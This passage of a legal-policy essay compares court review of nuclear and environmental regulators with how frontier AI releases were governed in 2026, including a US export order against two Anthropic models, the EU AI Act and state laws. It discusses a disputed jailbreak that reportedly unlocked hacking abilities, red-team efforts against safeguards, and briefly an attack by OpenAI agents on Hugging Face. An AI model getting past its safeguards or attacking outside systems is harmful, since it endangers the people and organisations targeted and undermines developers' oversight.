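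The opponents had therefore established that the NRC must consider the risk, but they never got to examine how it had done so. More than four and a half years passed between the two rulings. The Ninth Circuit reached a similar result in *SDNBCC v. USDOD* (2016), about a Navy site in San Diego. It held that the Navy had to address terrorism, then found that the Navy had done so well enough.

A challenge to an AI regulator could easily go the same way. If the regulator ignored misuse because nobody could estimate its probability, a court might quash its acceptance of the safety argument. The regulator could then ask intelligence officials to describe some plausible attackers, judge the risk acceptable and keep the details secret.

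### The opposite answer at Oyster Creek

In March 2009 another appeals court, the Third Circuit, disagreed with the 2006 ruling in a case about the Oyster Creek nuclear plant. New Jersey's environment department had wanted the NRC to study an aircraft attack before it renewed the plant's licence for 20 years. Within days of the judgment, Michael Bauser, a lawyer for the nuclear industry's trade association, the Nuclear Energy Institute, sent it to three NRC licensing boards (Bauser (2009), in *Recent Court of Appeals Decision in New Jersey Dep't. of Environmental Protection*).

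The judges gave two separate reasons for refusing. The first was that renewing a licence does not cause a terrorist attack in the sense that NEPA requires. An attack would happen only if a criminal carried it out and the authorities responsible for air security failed to stop it, and the NRC has no power over the airspace above a plant. The judges compared this with an earlier case in which they had held fertiliser manufacturers not legally responsible for the 1993 bombing of the World Trade Center.

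Their other reason was that the NRC had already considered the matter. In a general study of all nuclear plants, the NRC had said it could not accurately quantify the threat of sabotage but considered the risk small. It expected sabotage to do no more damage than the severe accidents it had already studied. New Jersey argued that the "mere assertion of unquantifiability" does not excuse an agency from analysing a risk. The Third Circuit agreed on the law, but held that New Jersey had to show how the NRC could evaluate the risk more meaningfully, and that the state had not done so.

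Legal Planet's *NEPA and terrorism* describes the result as a split between the circuits. The facts differ somewhat, since Diablo Canyon involved a new storage facility and Oyster Creek an existing plant. But the Oyster Creek judges said plainly that the first court had used the wrong test of causation.

The Third Circuit's reasoning about causation seems less suited to AI. The NRC cannot patrol the airspace over a reactor, but an AI regulator could require a developer to add safeguards against misuse, so the danger would be at least partly within the regulator's control. If a model causes harm without anyone directing it to, there may also be no criminal act between the regulator's decision and the harm.

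The burden of proof is a more serious obstacle for outsiders. To show that a regulator could have assessed a model better, they may need to test the model themselves or read the developer's results, and they probably won't have access to either.

Oyster Creek returned to the same court in a dispute over corrosion, a problem that was easier to measure. Objectors claimed that the operator's plans for detecting corrosion in a safety structure were inadequate. According to Justia's *U.S. 3rd Circuit Court of Appeals Opinion Summaries*, the judges examined the specific technical claims, noted that the licensing board and the NRC had explained themselves over hundreds of pages, and upheld the licence. The judges did not replace the regulator's conclusion with their own, even though engineers can measure corrosion.

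In *Seven County* (2025), the Supreme Court made challenges under NEPA even harder. An agency had approved an 88-mile railway in Utah without fully studying the extra oil drilling and refining it might encourage. The Court held that agencies need not study the effects of separate projects, and that judges should defer substantially to an agency's choices about the scope and detail of its study. The case did not concern terrorism or unquantifiable risk, so it does not directly overrule the 2006 decision, but the NRC would now have a much better argument that an attack is too remote to study. The duty to give reasons under *State Farm* does not depend on NEPA, so *Seven County* leaves it unchanged.

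### Residual risk in Germany

German judges reached a similar division of labour through constitutional law. In 1978 the Federal Constitutional Court considered whether the law used to license a new type of reactor at Kalkar was too vague. The law required precautions against damage in line with "the state of science and technology". The court held that parliament could leave the phrase open, because a fixed rule would go out of date and might protect people less well. It also held that the constitution does not require certainty that an accident will never happen. Once precautions have made damage practically inconceivable, citizens must accept the "residual risk" that lies beyond human knowledge.

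In 1985, in a case about a planned reactor at Wyhl, the Federal Administrative Court held that the executive is responsible for deciding which risks are merely residual. Judges check whether the licensing authority investigated enough and avoided arbitrary assumptions, but they do not replace its assessment with theirs. The authority must take account of scientific uncertainty, and it may not ignore a danger merely because present knowledge can neither confirm nor rule out the cause.

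Although this leaves courts little to do in principle, the owner of a store for used nuclear fuel at Brunsbüttel, in northern Germany, lost its licence in a case about protection against deliberate attack. A neighbour challenged the 2003 licence, and a regional court at first held that protection against terrorism served only the general public, so an individual could not sue over it. In 2008 the Federal Administrative Court disagreed, holding that neighbours may demand the necessary protection against attacks and that the licensing authority could not simply dismiss terrorism as residual risk.

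The regional court then quashed the licence in 2013. It found that the authority had not properly investigated what would happen if terrorists crashed a very large airliner, the Airbus A380, into the store or fired modern anti-tank weapons at the casks. The federal court refused permission for a further appeal in 2015.

The judges found that the authority had not done enough to justify its conclusion, which is the kind of review that the Wyhl decision allows. They did not find that the store was unsafe. But by deciding that the authority should have examined a particular aircraft, they came close to deciding which dangers a safety assessment must cover. Secrecy had helped the NRC in California, but here it seems to have hurt the authority, which could not rely on documents that it would not show the court.

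The casks of waste had nowhere else to go after the ruling, so the state's nuclear supervisor ordered that they stay in the store. In 2021 the German parliament amended the Atomic Energy Act to confirm that assessing protection against such attacks is a matter for the executive.

### "Reasonably satisfied" in Australia, and precaution in the EU

Two Australian cases show how a legal test can decide a dispute before anyone examines the risk. Both concerned environment plans, not safety cases. The offshore regulator, NOPSEMA, must be "reasonably satisfied" that a plan meets legal criteria, which include consultation with the people whose interests the activity may affect.

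NOPSEMA accepted a plan by the energy company Santos to drill for gas north of the Tiwi Islands. Dennis Tipakalippa, an elder from the islands, said that Santos had not consulted his clan about its traditional connection to the sea. In 2022 the Federal Court quashed the acceptance, and an appeal court upheld that ruling. The judges held that the clan's connection to the sea was an interest that required consultation. They also held that NOPSEMA could not have been reasonably satisfied on the material it had, because Santos had misunderstood whom it needed to consult.

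In the second case, NOPSEMA doubted whether the energy company Woodside had finished consulting people about an underwater survey that uses loud blasts of sound. It accepted the plan on condition that Woodside consult further. Raelene Cooper, a Mardudhunera woman, sued. In 2023 the Federal Court held that the regulator had to be satisfied with the consultation before it accepted the plan, and could not use a condition to have the consultation completed later.

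This could matter for a regulator of frontier AI, which may well want to accept a model now and require some of the tests later. In the 1990s HSE accepted North Sea safety cases on the basis of promised improvements, which might have been unlawful under a law worded like the Australian one. That would depend on whether the law required the missing item before acceptance. NOPSEMA later accepted revised plans for both projects, so here too the regulator could reach the same result by correcting its procedure.

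European Union courts have heard the opposite complaint, that the authorities were too cautious. In 1998 the Council of the EU banned virginiamycin, an antibiotic that farmers fed to healthy animals to make them grow faster. It feared that bacteria would become resistant and that the resistance would spread to people. The Council's scientific advisers did not think the evidence showed an immediate risk. Pfizer, which made the drug, asked the Court of First Instance to annul the ban.

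Pfizer lost in 2002. The court held that authorities may act before science has fully proved a danger, but only if some scientific evidence supports the concern. A purely hypothetical risk is not enough. Authorities may also depart from their advisers' opinion if they give reasons of a comparable scientific standard. Where the science is complex, the court looks only for a "manifest error" of assessment, an abuse of power or a clear breach of the limits of discretion.

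A European regulator that refused an AI model could therefore probably defend the decision with laboratory tests in which the model behaved dangerously, even if nobody could say how likely that behaviour was in ordinary use. The decision would be harder to defend if it relied only on a theory that future models might behave that way. The judgment does not make clear how much evidence is needed to show that a risk is more than purely hypothetical, and people often disagree about this with AI.

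### What courts police, and where the pattern breaks

| Case | Result | Deciding point |
|---|---|---|
| *Baltimore Gas* (1983) | Upheld | The NRC disclosed the uncertainty and explained its decision |
| *State Farm* (1983) | Quashed | The agency ignored an obvious alternative |
| Reactor improvements (1987) | Quashed | The NRC allowed cost into the wrong test |
| Reactor improvements (1989) | Upheld | The NRC had corrected the test |
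| Diablo Canyon (2006) | Quashed | The NRC refused to consider the risk at all |
| Diablo Canyon (2011) | Upheld | The NRC had considered it and could keep the details secret |
| Oyster Creek (2009) | Upheld | An attack was too indirect, and the NRC had already assessed it |
| Brunsbüttel (2013) | Quashed | The authority investigated attacks inadequately |
| Tipakalippa and Cooper (2022–23) | Quashed | Consultation was incomplete |
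| *Pfizer* (2002) | Upheld | The Council had evidence and gave reasons |

When the judges quashed a decision, they did so because the regulator had used the wrong test, missed a step or left a gap in its reasoning. They never held that a regulator had considered the right things and explained itself properly but still accepted too much risk. These are prominent cases, not a random sample, so they cannot show how often challengers win. But they support the view that courts intervene more readily over the legal test, the process and the reasons than over the judgement about risk.

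The pattern is weakest where a judge has to decide whether an investigation went far enough. At Brunsbüttel, the judges thought the authority had stopped investigating too soon, which was itself a judgement about risk. A judge who asked why an AI regulator had not tested a model with better tools would be making a similar judgement, even if the ruling described it as a fault in the process. The pattern also fails when evidence is secret, because judges can then end up examining too little. In the second Diablo Canyon case, the judges could confirm that the NRC had considered an attack, but the opponents had no chance to show them any flaws in its analysis.

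Winning in court sometimes changes the outcome. After *State Farm*, the road safety agency brought back a requirement for automatic protection in cars. More often in these cases, the regulator corrected the fault and went ahead. Even then, winning has some value, since the NRC based its second decision at Diablo Canyon on a study it had previously refused to do.

For an AI model, the corrected decision would probably come too late to matter. An outsider who wanted to stop a release would have to persuade a judge to suspend the regulator's acceptance before a full hearing. Judges usually compare the harm of waiting with the harm of going ahead, so the judge would have to form some view of how dangerous the model was, within days and with less evidence than the regulator had.

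## Who decides about frontier AI now, and what can be challenged?

In June 2026 the US government made Anthropic withdraw two frontier AI models, and no court ever ruled on whether the order was lawful. The Commerce Department had used export control law, which Congress has largely exempted from judicial review. Elsewhere the developer usually decides whether to release its model, and the government can at most examine it first or intervene afterwards. This was the position in early December 2026:

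| System | Who decides on release | Test | Published reasons | Who can overturn the decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US export controls | Commerce Department | Threat to national security, with no published threshold | None required | Commerce itself, or a court in rare cases |
| US voluntary review | The developer, after government testing | Secret | None required | Nobody, because the review formally binds no one |
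| European Union | The developer, though the Commission can later restrict or recall the model | Whether the developer has assessed and reduced serious risks | The Commission must give the company reasons | EU courts, if the Commission intervenes |
| California | The developer | Whether it published and followed its own safety framework | The developer's own reports | Nobody, though a court decides on penalties |
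| United Kingdom | The developer | None in law | None required | Nobody |

### The order of 12 June

On 2 June President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which invited AI developers to let the government examine their most advanced models before release. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), disclaims any mandatory licensing. Ten days later the Commerce Department used a different law to impose a licence requirement on Anthropic.

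The requirement covered Claude Mythos 5, which had strong hacking abilities, and Claude Fable 5, a version with extra safeguards for public use. An official told Axios that the administration had first tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release, according to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*.

The letter ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign-national employees. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone.

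The letter was legally an "is informed" notice, with which Commerce tells a single company in confidence that it now needs a licence for a particular export. Commerce had sent such letters fairly regularly about sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* calls the breadth of this one unprecedented.

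Commerce cited national security. It relied on a rule about military-intelligence uses in a group of countries including China, Russia and Venezuela, but it barred foreign nationals of every country. According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, Commerce also did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible. The government did not publish the letter, but Bloomberg did on 16 June.

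### The disputed jailbreak

The government was worried about a "jailbreak", a way of getting past a model's safeguards. Gold reported for CNN in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* that the warning came from Amazon, which said the jailbreak gave Fable 5 the abilities of Mythos 5.

Anthropic disputed this in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). It understood the method as essentially asking the model to read some software and fix any flaws. In the demonstration it reviewed, the model had found a few minor, known flaws. Anthropic said that other public models could find them without a jailbreak, and that the government had given it only verbal evidence.

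Before the release, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and private testers had worked with Anthropic for thousands of hours in total to attack Fable 5's safeguards. None had found a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of harmful abilities.

Both sides could have been partly right. A method that finds old, easy flaws might also find new and serious ones, and a small demonstration cannot rule this out. A better test would have been to try the method on software with serious, unpublished flaws and compare the results with those of Mythos 5 and a rival model. The government may have done this, but its letter to Anthropic did not mention such a test or give any details of its concern.

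The standard was also unclear. Anthropic thinks no developer can yet make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks, and it expects someone to find universal jailbreaks eventually. It had aimed to make jailbreaks narrow or expensive and to detect attacks quickly. It argued that if the government recalled every model with a narrow jailbreak, no developer could release a new model.

This is a good objection to a rule that models must have no jailbreaks. It is weaker if the government was asking for stronger safeguards only on models with exceptional hacking abilities. Outsiders could not tell which rule Commerce was applying, and Anthropic may not have known either.

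Anthropic said that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

Some people suspected the government was singling out Anthropic, because the Department of War had designated it a supply chain risk in February. The government's treatment of OpenAI two weeks later made this less likely.

### From partial clearance to approval

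On 26 June Commerce allowed more than 100 American organisations and government agencies to use Mythos 5 again, according to Slaughter and May's *Frontier AI And Federal Cybersecurity Oversight* (2026). Commerce lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic began restoring access the next day. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5.

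Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that the company had agreed to look for security risks in the models, tell the government about malicious activity, and work with it on standards and releases, including those of future models. Outlook Business' *US Lifts Export Ban on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable*, which relays a Reuters report, quotes these terms.

Slaughter and May reports that restrictions on Mythos 5 remained for organisations outside the United States, but according to the Reuters report, Lutnick said that neither model needed a special licence any longer. Both could be true if Anthropic limited foreign access by choice or by agreement.

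Anthropic's promises do not show how the government dealt with the jailbreak. The government may have decided that the jailbreak was harmless, accepted new safeguards against it, or accepted a say over later releases instead. Commerce published nothing like ONR's records, which separate the legal test from other reasons for granting permission.

OpenAI went through a less formal process at about the same time. On 26 June it released its new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to a small group of partners at the government's request. OpenAI shared the names of proposed customers with the government, which gave feedback, according to Roytburg and Nolan (2026) in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*. *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* reports that the group included around 20 organisations, which OpenAI did not name.

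An unnamed source told Axios that the government intervened because the model had "Mythos-like" capability. In *White House Will Ad Hoc Decide Who Can Individually Access GPT-5.6*, thezvi considers that phrase likely to cause confusion. OpenAI concluded that Sol did not reach the "Critical" threshold for hacking in its Preparedness Framework. In tests on two web browsers, the model found flaws and some building blocks of an attack but did not produce a complete working attack by itself. OpenAI accepted that such tests cannot capture every way people might use a model, and gave this as one reason for a phased release.

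OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) objected to making this process the "long-term default", partly because it kept the model from people who defend computer systems. The company's chief executive, Sam Altman, said extensive safety testing was not a bad idea but he disliked the government "picking the customers".

The Commerce Department's testing centre examined GPT-5.6, and OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer questions, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump administration approves OpenAI's GPT-5.6 rollout after safety testing*. OpenAI released the model to the public on 9 July, after the administration approved it.

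OpenAI described its cooperation as voluntary, and no law required it. But two weeks earlier, Commerce had shown what it could do to a company that refused to pause a release. A developer in that position might reasonably treat the next request as an order. If it complies, it also loses the chance to challenge the request in court, because a court has little to review when a company has agreed.

Jonathan Iwry, a fellow at the Wharton Accountable AI Lab, called the result "effectively a backdoor licensing regime". Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the administration, said this informal regime had "no consistent rules". Other critics pointed out that it had no published criteria or appeal process, so the government could favour some companies over others. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) adds that the government lacks proportionate remedies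 for the problems it finds.

The process also covers only part of the danger. Thezvi points out that holding back a release does not slow development inside the company. For example, choosing OpenAI's customers could not have prevented its agents' attack on Hugging Face in July.

### Whether using a model is an export

Commerce's power over Fable 5 depended on whether letting a foreign national use the model counts as exporting it. Sending someone the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, probably counts, but a user of Fable 5 receives only its answers.

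For foreign nationals inside the United States, whether these rules apply depends on whether Anthropic "releases" technology or source code to them. The Harvard Law Review essay argues that it does not. The Commerce Department stated in 2016 that potential access to technology alone is not a release, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. The rules also exclude object code, the version of a program that a computer runs, even though an engineer can sometimes recover the source code from it.

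Commerce's best reply is probably that access allows distillation, in which a rival asks a model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. This could give a foreign company much of what it would get from the weights. Anthropic has accused Chinese developers, including DeepSeek, of extracting its models' abilities this way. The essay argues that if the possibility of laborious copying does not make object code a release, it should not make access to a model a release either.

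In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) calls the government's legal authority "plausible" but finds the facts unclear. He has suggested that an individual answer from a model might count as controlled technology if it contains information needed to develop a regulated item. Such information could include instructions for a weapon, but Commerce's letter restricted the models as a whole.

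In May 2025, Commerce rescinded a Biden administration rule that would have created an export category for model weights. Keeping the rule might have given Commerce a firmer basis for the order. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) describes the order as expanding export law from transfers of technology to the mere use of a model.

### What a court could still review

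Even a strong argument about the word "release" might not help in court. Section 4821 of the Export Control Reform Act (U.S. Code, *Administrative procedure*, 2024) exempts export control decisions from most of the law that governs American agencies. Commerce does not have to consult the public before it makes an export rule, and nobody can challenge its decisions through ordinary judicial review. The exemption therefore removes the duty to explain decisions, which the road safety agency violated in *State Farm*.

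The section has two exceptions, both for penalties. Commerce must generally offer a formal hearing before it fines a company for breaking export rules or the related rules on foreign boycotts. A company that obeyed the June order therefore got no hearing. It might have got one by defying the order, but few companies would do that, since a wilful breach is a crime.

A challenger can still claim that Commerce acted *ultra vires*, or outside its legal powers. The D.C. Circuit's *Changji Esquel Textile Co. v. Raimondo* (2022) shows how hard such a claim is to win. Commerce had barred a spinning mill in Xinjiang from receiving American exports because it believed the mill used forced labour. The mill argued that the relevant part of the Act mentioned threats such as weapons and terrorism but not human rights.

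The judges ruled against the mill because another part of the Act lets Commerce take "any other action" necessary to carry out the Act. To win, the mill had to show that Commerce had broken a specific, clear and mandatory limit in the statute, and an ordinary misreading was not enough. The judges repeated an earlier description of claims that must meet this standard as "essentially a Hail Mary pass", a desperate long throw in American football. They also deferred to the government on foreign affairs and national security.

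The argument about "release" has a further weakness against the June order, because the word comes from Commerce's regulations and the D.C. Circuit doubted that an agency acts *ultra vires* by breaking its own regulations. A better argument may come from the Act itself. Commerce relied partly on a provision for interim controls on emerging technology, under which officials from several agencies are supposed to identify the technology first. A challenger could ask whether they had ever done so for Fable 5. Commerce would probably respond by invoking its power to take any other necessary action, as it did against the mill.

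Moloney (2025), in *BIS Meets Loper Bright*, considers whether judges will question Commerce's broad reading of "national security" after *Loper Bright*. The decision may well have little effect on a case like this one, because it rests on the ordinary judicial review law, from which Congress has exempted export controls. The D.C. Circuit had also held that *ultra vires* review favoured the government more than the deference that *Loper Bright* ended.

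American courts would probably also hear constitutional claims, because they are reluctant to find that Congress has barred such claims. A developer might argue that it was denied due process because it got no warning, detailed reasons or chance to reply. Users might argue that the order restricted speech. In 2000, in a dispute over export controls on encryption, another appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code. The law is less settled on whether it protects a model's answers, and a judge would weigh any such right against the government's security concerns.

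Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer that had built its product on Fable 5, sued in federal court in Washington on 23 June to have the order cancelled. The company argued that the order went beyond the Export Control Reform Act, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). It dropped the case once Anthropic restored access.

Its lawyer, Diana Shutzer, said the case was about whether an agency could shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process", according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. American courts can sometimes decide a dispute that has already ended if it is likely to recur and always ends too quickly for a trial. An 18-day shutdown might qualify, but a plaintiff would have to keep the case going after regaining access.

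Commerce's rules also allow some internal appeals to the department's Under Secretary for Industry and Security. Such an appeal would have been of limited use here, because the Secretary, who outranks the Under Secretary, announced the approval and lifted the controls.

### The unpublished framework

Executive Order 14409 makes the Director of the National Security Agency (NSA), an American intelligence agency, responsible for deciding which models are "covered frontier models", using a classified benchmark of hacking ability. A developer may then give the government access for up to 30 days before it shares the model with other trusted partners, and may work with the government to choose those partners. The administration had considered a 90-day period but shortened it after industry objected.

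The benchmark identifies which models are powerful enough to examine. The order has no test for whether a covered model is safe enough to release, and no procedure for cases where the government still has doubts after 30 days. It also covers only hacking, so a model could fall outside it even if it could help with a biological weapon or evade its developer's control.

The order's disclaimer of compulsory licensing gives developers little protection. It applies only to the part of the order that creates this framework, and another clause preserves the powers agencies have under other laws. Commerce could therefore send another letter like the one to Anthropic. The order also states that it creates no rights anyone can enforce in court, so a developer that felt coerced could not sue to enforce the disclaimer.

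In July, the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warned of gaps if major developers declined to take part, the criteria covered too few models, or 30 days was too short to find the risks. Outsiders cannot easily check the last two conditions. On 3 August, an official confirmed that the framework was final but gave no details of its contents, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*.

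The administration had still not published the framework by 13 October. On that date, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed what remained unclear, including which models the framework covers, who has access to it, and whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. AISI in particular needs an answer to the last question.

Keeping a hacking benchmark secret makes sense, because a developer that had seen the questions could train a model to do well or badly on them. This does not explain why the procedure is also secret. ONR publishes its instructions to inspectors but not the security plans they assess.

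### The testing centre and the White House

The Commerce Department's testing centre, which examined GPT-5.6, is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Two unnamed former officials told the Associated Press that officials at the centre were recently asked to report informally to a White House office (*Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting*, 2026). The White House did not answer specific questions about this.

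In April the administration hired a director for the centre and dismissed him within days. His successor resigned after a few months, and the head of the centre's parent institute has been acting director since. The centre's budget is $10m a year, about an eighth the size of AISI's. It has stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems perform, and in August members of Congress began asking why.

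Critics fear that the White House could alter or soften the centre's findings to please the industry. Others think a closer relationship could bring the centre more influence and money. The report does not show that anybody has changed a finding, and two anonymous sources are fairly weak evidence of how the arrangement works.

But the White House also asked OpenAI to restrict GPT-5.6. If it wants a model released and hears the test results first, it can press for milder wording before anyone else reads them. As long as the centre publishes nothing, courts and journalists can't compare its test reports with the decisions that followed, so they can't easily discover whether officials ignored its advice.

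### The White House Accord

On 29 September six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump, who prefers that name for AI. The document is one page long. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes its four layers:

- The company monitors its models during training and use, including for unintended access to other computer systems.
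- An internal team checks that the monitoring works and fixes any problems.
- An independent external auditor assesses the same controls.
- An independent committee of the board receives reports from the team and the auditor.

On 3 December officials met the six signatories (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) to set dates. According to CNA, the companies agreed to form their internal teams and hire auditors by 31 December 2026. They committed to minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027, and will "aim" to have their board committees meet by then.

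The Accord improves on a developer checking itself if the auditors can see enough and are willing to criticise. But it gives them no power to stop a release, and like Boeing's authorised representatives, they depend on the company they check for their pay. The administration has not explained how it will monitor compliance.

The Accord is voluntary, so neither the government nor the public can go to court simply because a company breaks it. The Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive business practices, might act against a company that falsely told customers it had an independent auditor. Such an action would punish the false statement but would not settle whether the model was safe.

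The companies could also face lawsuits for cooperating too closely. The Accord has them meet regularly to set standards, which Crowell & Moring thinks may raise competition concerns. Plaintiffs have already sued AI companies for allegedly coordinating to slow development.

### A bill for compulsory review

On 10 November, Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced the American AI Security Act, which would replace the voluntary review with a compulsory one. Developers would have to give the NSA access to a covered model before its first release and again after substantial changes. The NSA would look for abilities that could help with serious cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons.

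The review would last 30 days and could be extended by another 30. A developer would generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before release, but could go ahead if the government missed its deadline, according to MeriTalk. Whether a developer could contest the recommendations in court would depend partly on whether Congress placed the new law inside the export control statute, which exempts actions taken under it from ordinary judicial review.

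The bill went to the House committees on Energy and Commerce and on Intelligence. It will lapse if it has not passed by the end of this Congress on 3 January 2027. In November, Gottheimer was already talking about what the next Congress might do.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act does not require anyone to approve a frontier model before release. Article 55 requires the developer to assess and mitigate "systemic risks", broadly large-scale harms from the most capable models. The Act presumes a model is in this class if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations.

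Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties through its AI Office. The Office can demand documents and test a model itself or through independent experts. The Commission can ask a developer to reduce a risk if testing raises a "serious and substantiated concern". It can also ask the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model where necessary and appropriate. If the developer refuses access or ignores a request, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15m, whichever is higher.

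The Commission no longer has to negotiate for access, as it had to over Mythos in the spring. But its power is still more like the power to challenge a plant that is already running than the power to approve one before it starts.

The developer is also the first to decide how much risk is acceptable. Most large developers have signed the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, although Meta refused. A signatory must define its own criteria for accepting systemic risks, explain why they are appropriate, and leave a safety margin for uncertainty. It must not proceed if a model fails those criteria. It sends the AI Office its safety framework and a report on each model.

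Suppose a developer decides to accept a model unless a novice can use it to complete every step of making a pathogen. The AI Office could object that completing most of the steps is already too dangerous. But it would have to show that the criterion was inappropriate, and the Code contains no agreed number to settle the argument. Following the Code helps a company show that it has complied with the Act, but the Commission can still disagree.

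A company normally has about two months to ask the EU's General Court to annul a binding decision against it, and can then appeal to the Court of Justice on points of law. The Commission must have given reasons for its decision and let the company respond. The General Court would probably check a technical judgement about risk only for a "manifest error", as it did in *Pfizer*. A recall would stay in force during the case unless a judge suspended it.

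The courts have more power over fines, which they can cancel, reduce or increase under Article 101. In competition cases they have used this power only on the amount of the fine, and have reviewed the finding of a breach only for legality. If they do the same for AI, a court could decide afresh how much a developer must pay, but not whether its model was too dangerous.

As of early December, the Commission does not appear to have announced a fine, a recall or any other formal decision against a frontier model under these powers. Until it does, nobody can know how strictly it will read the Act. Outsiders also have little to challenge, because if the AI Office reads a weak report and does nothing, there is usually no decision for a court to annul. If there is a decision, anyone it is not addressed to generally has to show that it concerns them directly and individually before they can challenge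 it, which few members of the public could do.

### American states and the United Kingdom

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, relies on disclosure. Large developers must publish a safety framework, report on each new frontier model when they release it, and tell the state's emergency office about critical safety incidents. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1m for a violation, such as failing to follow the published framework.

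A judge would decide whether the company had broken its promise, which is much easier than deciding whether the promise was good enough. A developer could comply with the law by writing a modest framework that covered the required subjects and then following it. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is similar.

Illinois goes further by requiring safety audits, and California has passed laws creating a process to validate AI auditors, according to Crowell & Moring. These laws may make outside assessments more reliable, but they still leave the developer to decide whether to release a model.

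Britain has no statute that lets an official approve, refuse or recall a frontier model. AISI tests models that developers choose to share and can advise ministers, but cannot order a developer to do anything. A court would find it hard to review its conclusions about a model, since they do not bind anyone.

The Health and Safety at Work Act requires employers to protect people outside their workforce from risks created by their work, so far as is reasonably practicable. In principle, this general duty could apply to a developer that trained a dangerous model in Britain. But the Health and Safety Executive does not appear to have used it for this purpose, and most of the models that AISI tests come from American companies.

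## Would fixed rules, published reasons or deadlines make the decision less arbitrary?

The Commerce Department forced two of Anthropic's models off the market in June 2026 without a published test, and lifted the controls 18 days later without publishing its reasons. One remedy is to write down in advance what an official may demand of a developer. Lawyers have argued for decades about how much this helps, often using terms from *Discretionary Justice*, a 1969 book by the American law professor Kenneth Culp Davis.

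### Confining, structuring and checking

Davis wanted to reduce the injustice that officials cause when they use discretion. According to *Culp*, a review of his book by the sociologist Reiss (1970), he thought governments should remove unnecessary discretion and confine, structure and check the rest. Confining discretion means limiting it, mainly through rules. Structuring it means controlling how officials use it within those limits, mainly by making them work openly. Checking it means having somebody else supervise or review the decision. Davis thought each power needed its own balance of these, rather than as much as possible of each.

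A regulator that receives a new AI model every few weeks could use all three methods. The legislature could confine the regulator's discretion by listing the harms that justify a refusal, so that an official could not refuse a model because a minister disliked the company. The regulator could structure its decisions by publishing criteria and reasons, and a second official could check each decision before it took effect.

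Davis also warned that "the power to be lenient is the power to discriminate". AI developers compete closely, so if a regulator excuses one developer from six weeks of outside testing, that developer reaches the market six weeks before an equally good rival. The favoured company will not complain, and the rival may never find out about the exemption.

Reiss objected that rules can create discretion too, because somebody has to choose which rule applies, and a longer rulebook gives them more to choose from. Reiss also noted that Davis had no before-and-after evidence that his remedies reduced injustice. The evidence since then is mixed. Peer review narrowed the differences between King County's food inspectors, but second readers had no detectable effect at the Board of Veterans' Appeals.

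Reiss guessed that openness was the most important remedy but also the easiest to evade, because officials can settle a matter privately before the public hearing. An AI regulator could settle it with the developer by phone before the formal submission. Reiss added that professionals expect to use their judgement on individual cases and often dislike detailed rules. Such rules might therefore drive away the specialists an AI regulator most needs.

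### When a rule is worth writing

*Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) distinguishes rules from standards by when the law's requirements are settled. A rule, such as a speed limit, settles them before people act, while a standard, such as a duty to drive at a reasonable speed, leaves them open until somebody judges what a driver did. A rule takes more work to write because the research has to be done first. A standard takes more work each time it matters, because the company has to predict the official's view and the official has to work out an answer. Rules are therefore most worthwhile when similar cases keep arising.

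Suppose a regulator needs 60 staff-weeks to develop a fixed test of whether a model helps people make biological weapons. Applying it takes two staff-weeks per model, while judging whatever tests the developer chose takes six. The fixed test saves four staff-weeks per model, so the regulator recovers the 60 staff-weeks after 15 models, or 45 weeks if a model arrives every three weeks. If new training methods make the test useless after six months, the regulator will have used it on eight or nine models and spent about 25 more staff-weeks than it saved.

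A rule about how developers report their test results is a better use of staff time. It might take four staff-weeks to write and save half a staff-week per model, so it would make up the time spent on it after eight models, and it could last for years. A new regulator should probably write rules for reporting and record-keeping first, and leave the hardest tests of dangerous abilities to judgement for longer.

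A fixed test saves staff time, but it will pass some dangerous models and fail some safe ones, and the harm from a single dangerous model passing could far outweigh the savings. However, Kaplow points out that people are more likely to follow a rule they can read before they act. A developer that knows about a test before training can design the model to pass it safely, while one that learns of it just before release can only delay. Companies can also manipulate a standard more easily than a rule, because a developer that alone knows what a safeguard costs can exaggerate the cost when it argues that the safeguard is unreasonable.

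### Where the judgement goes when the law sets a number

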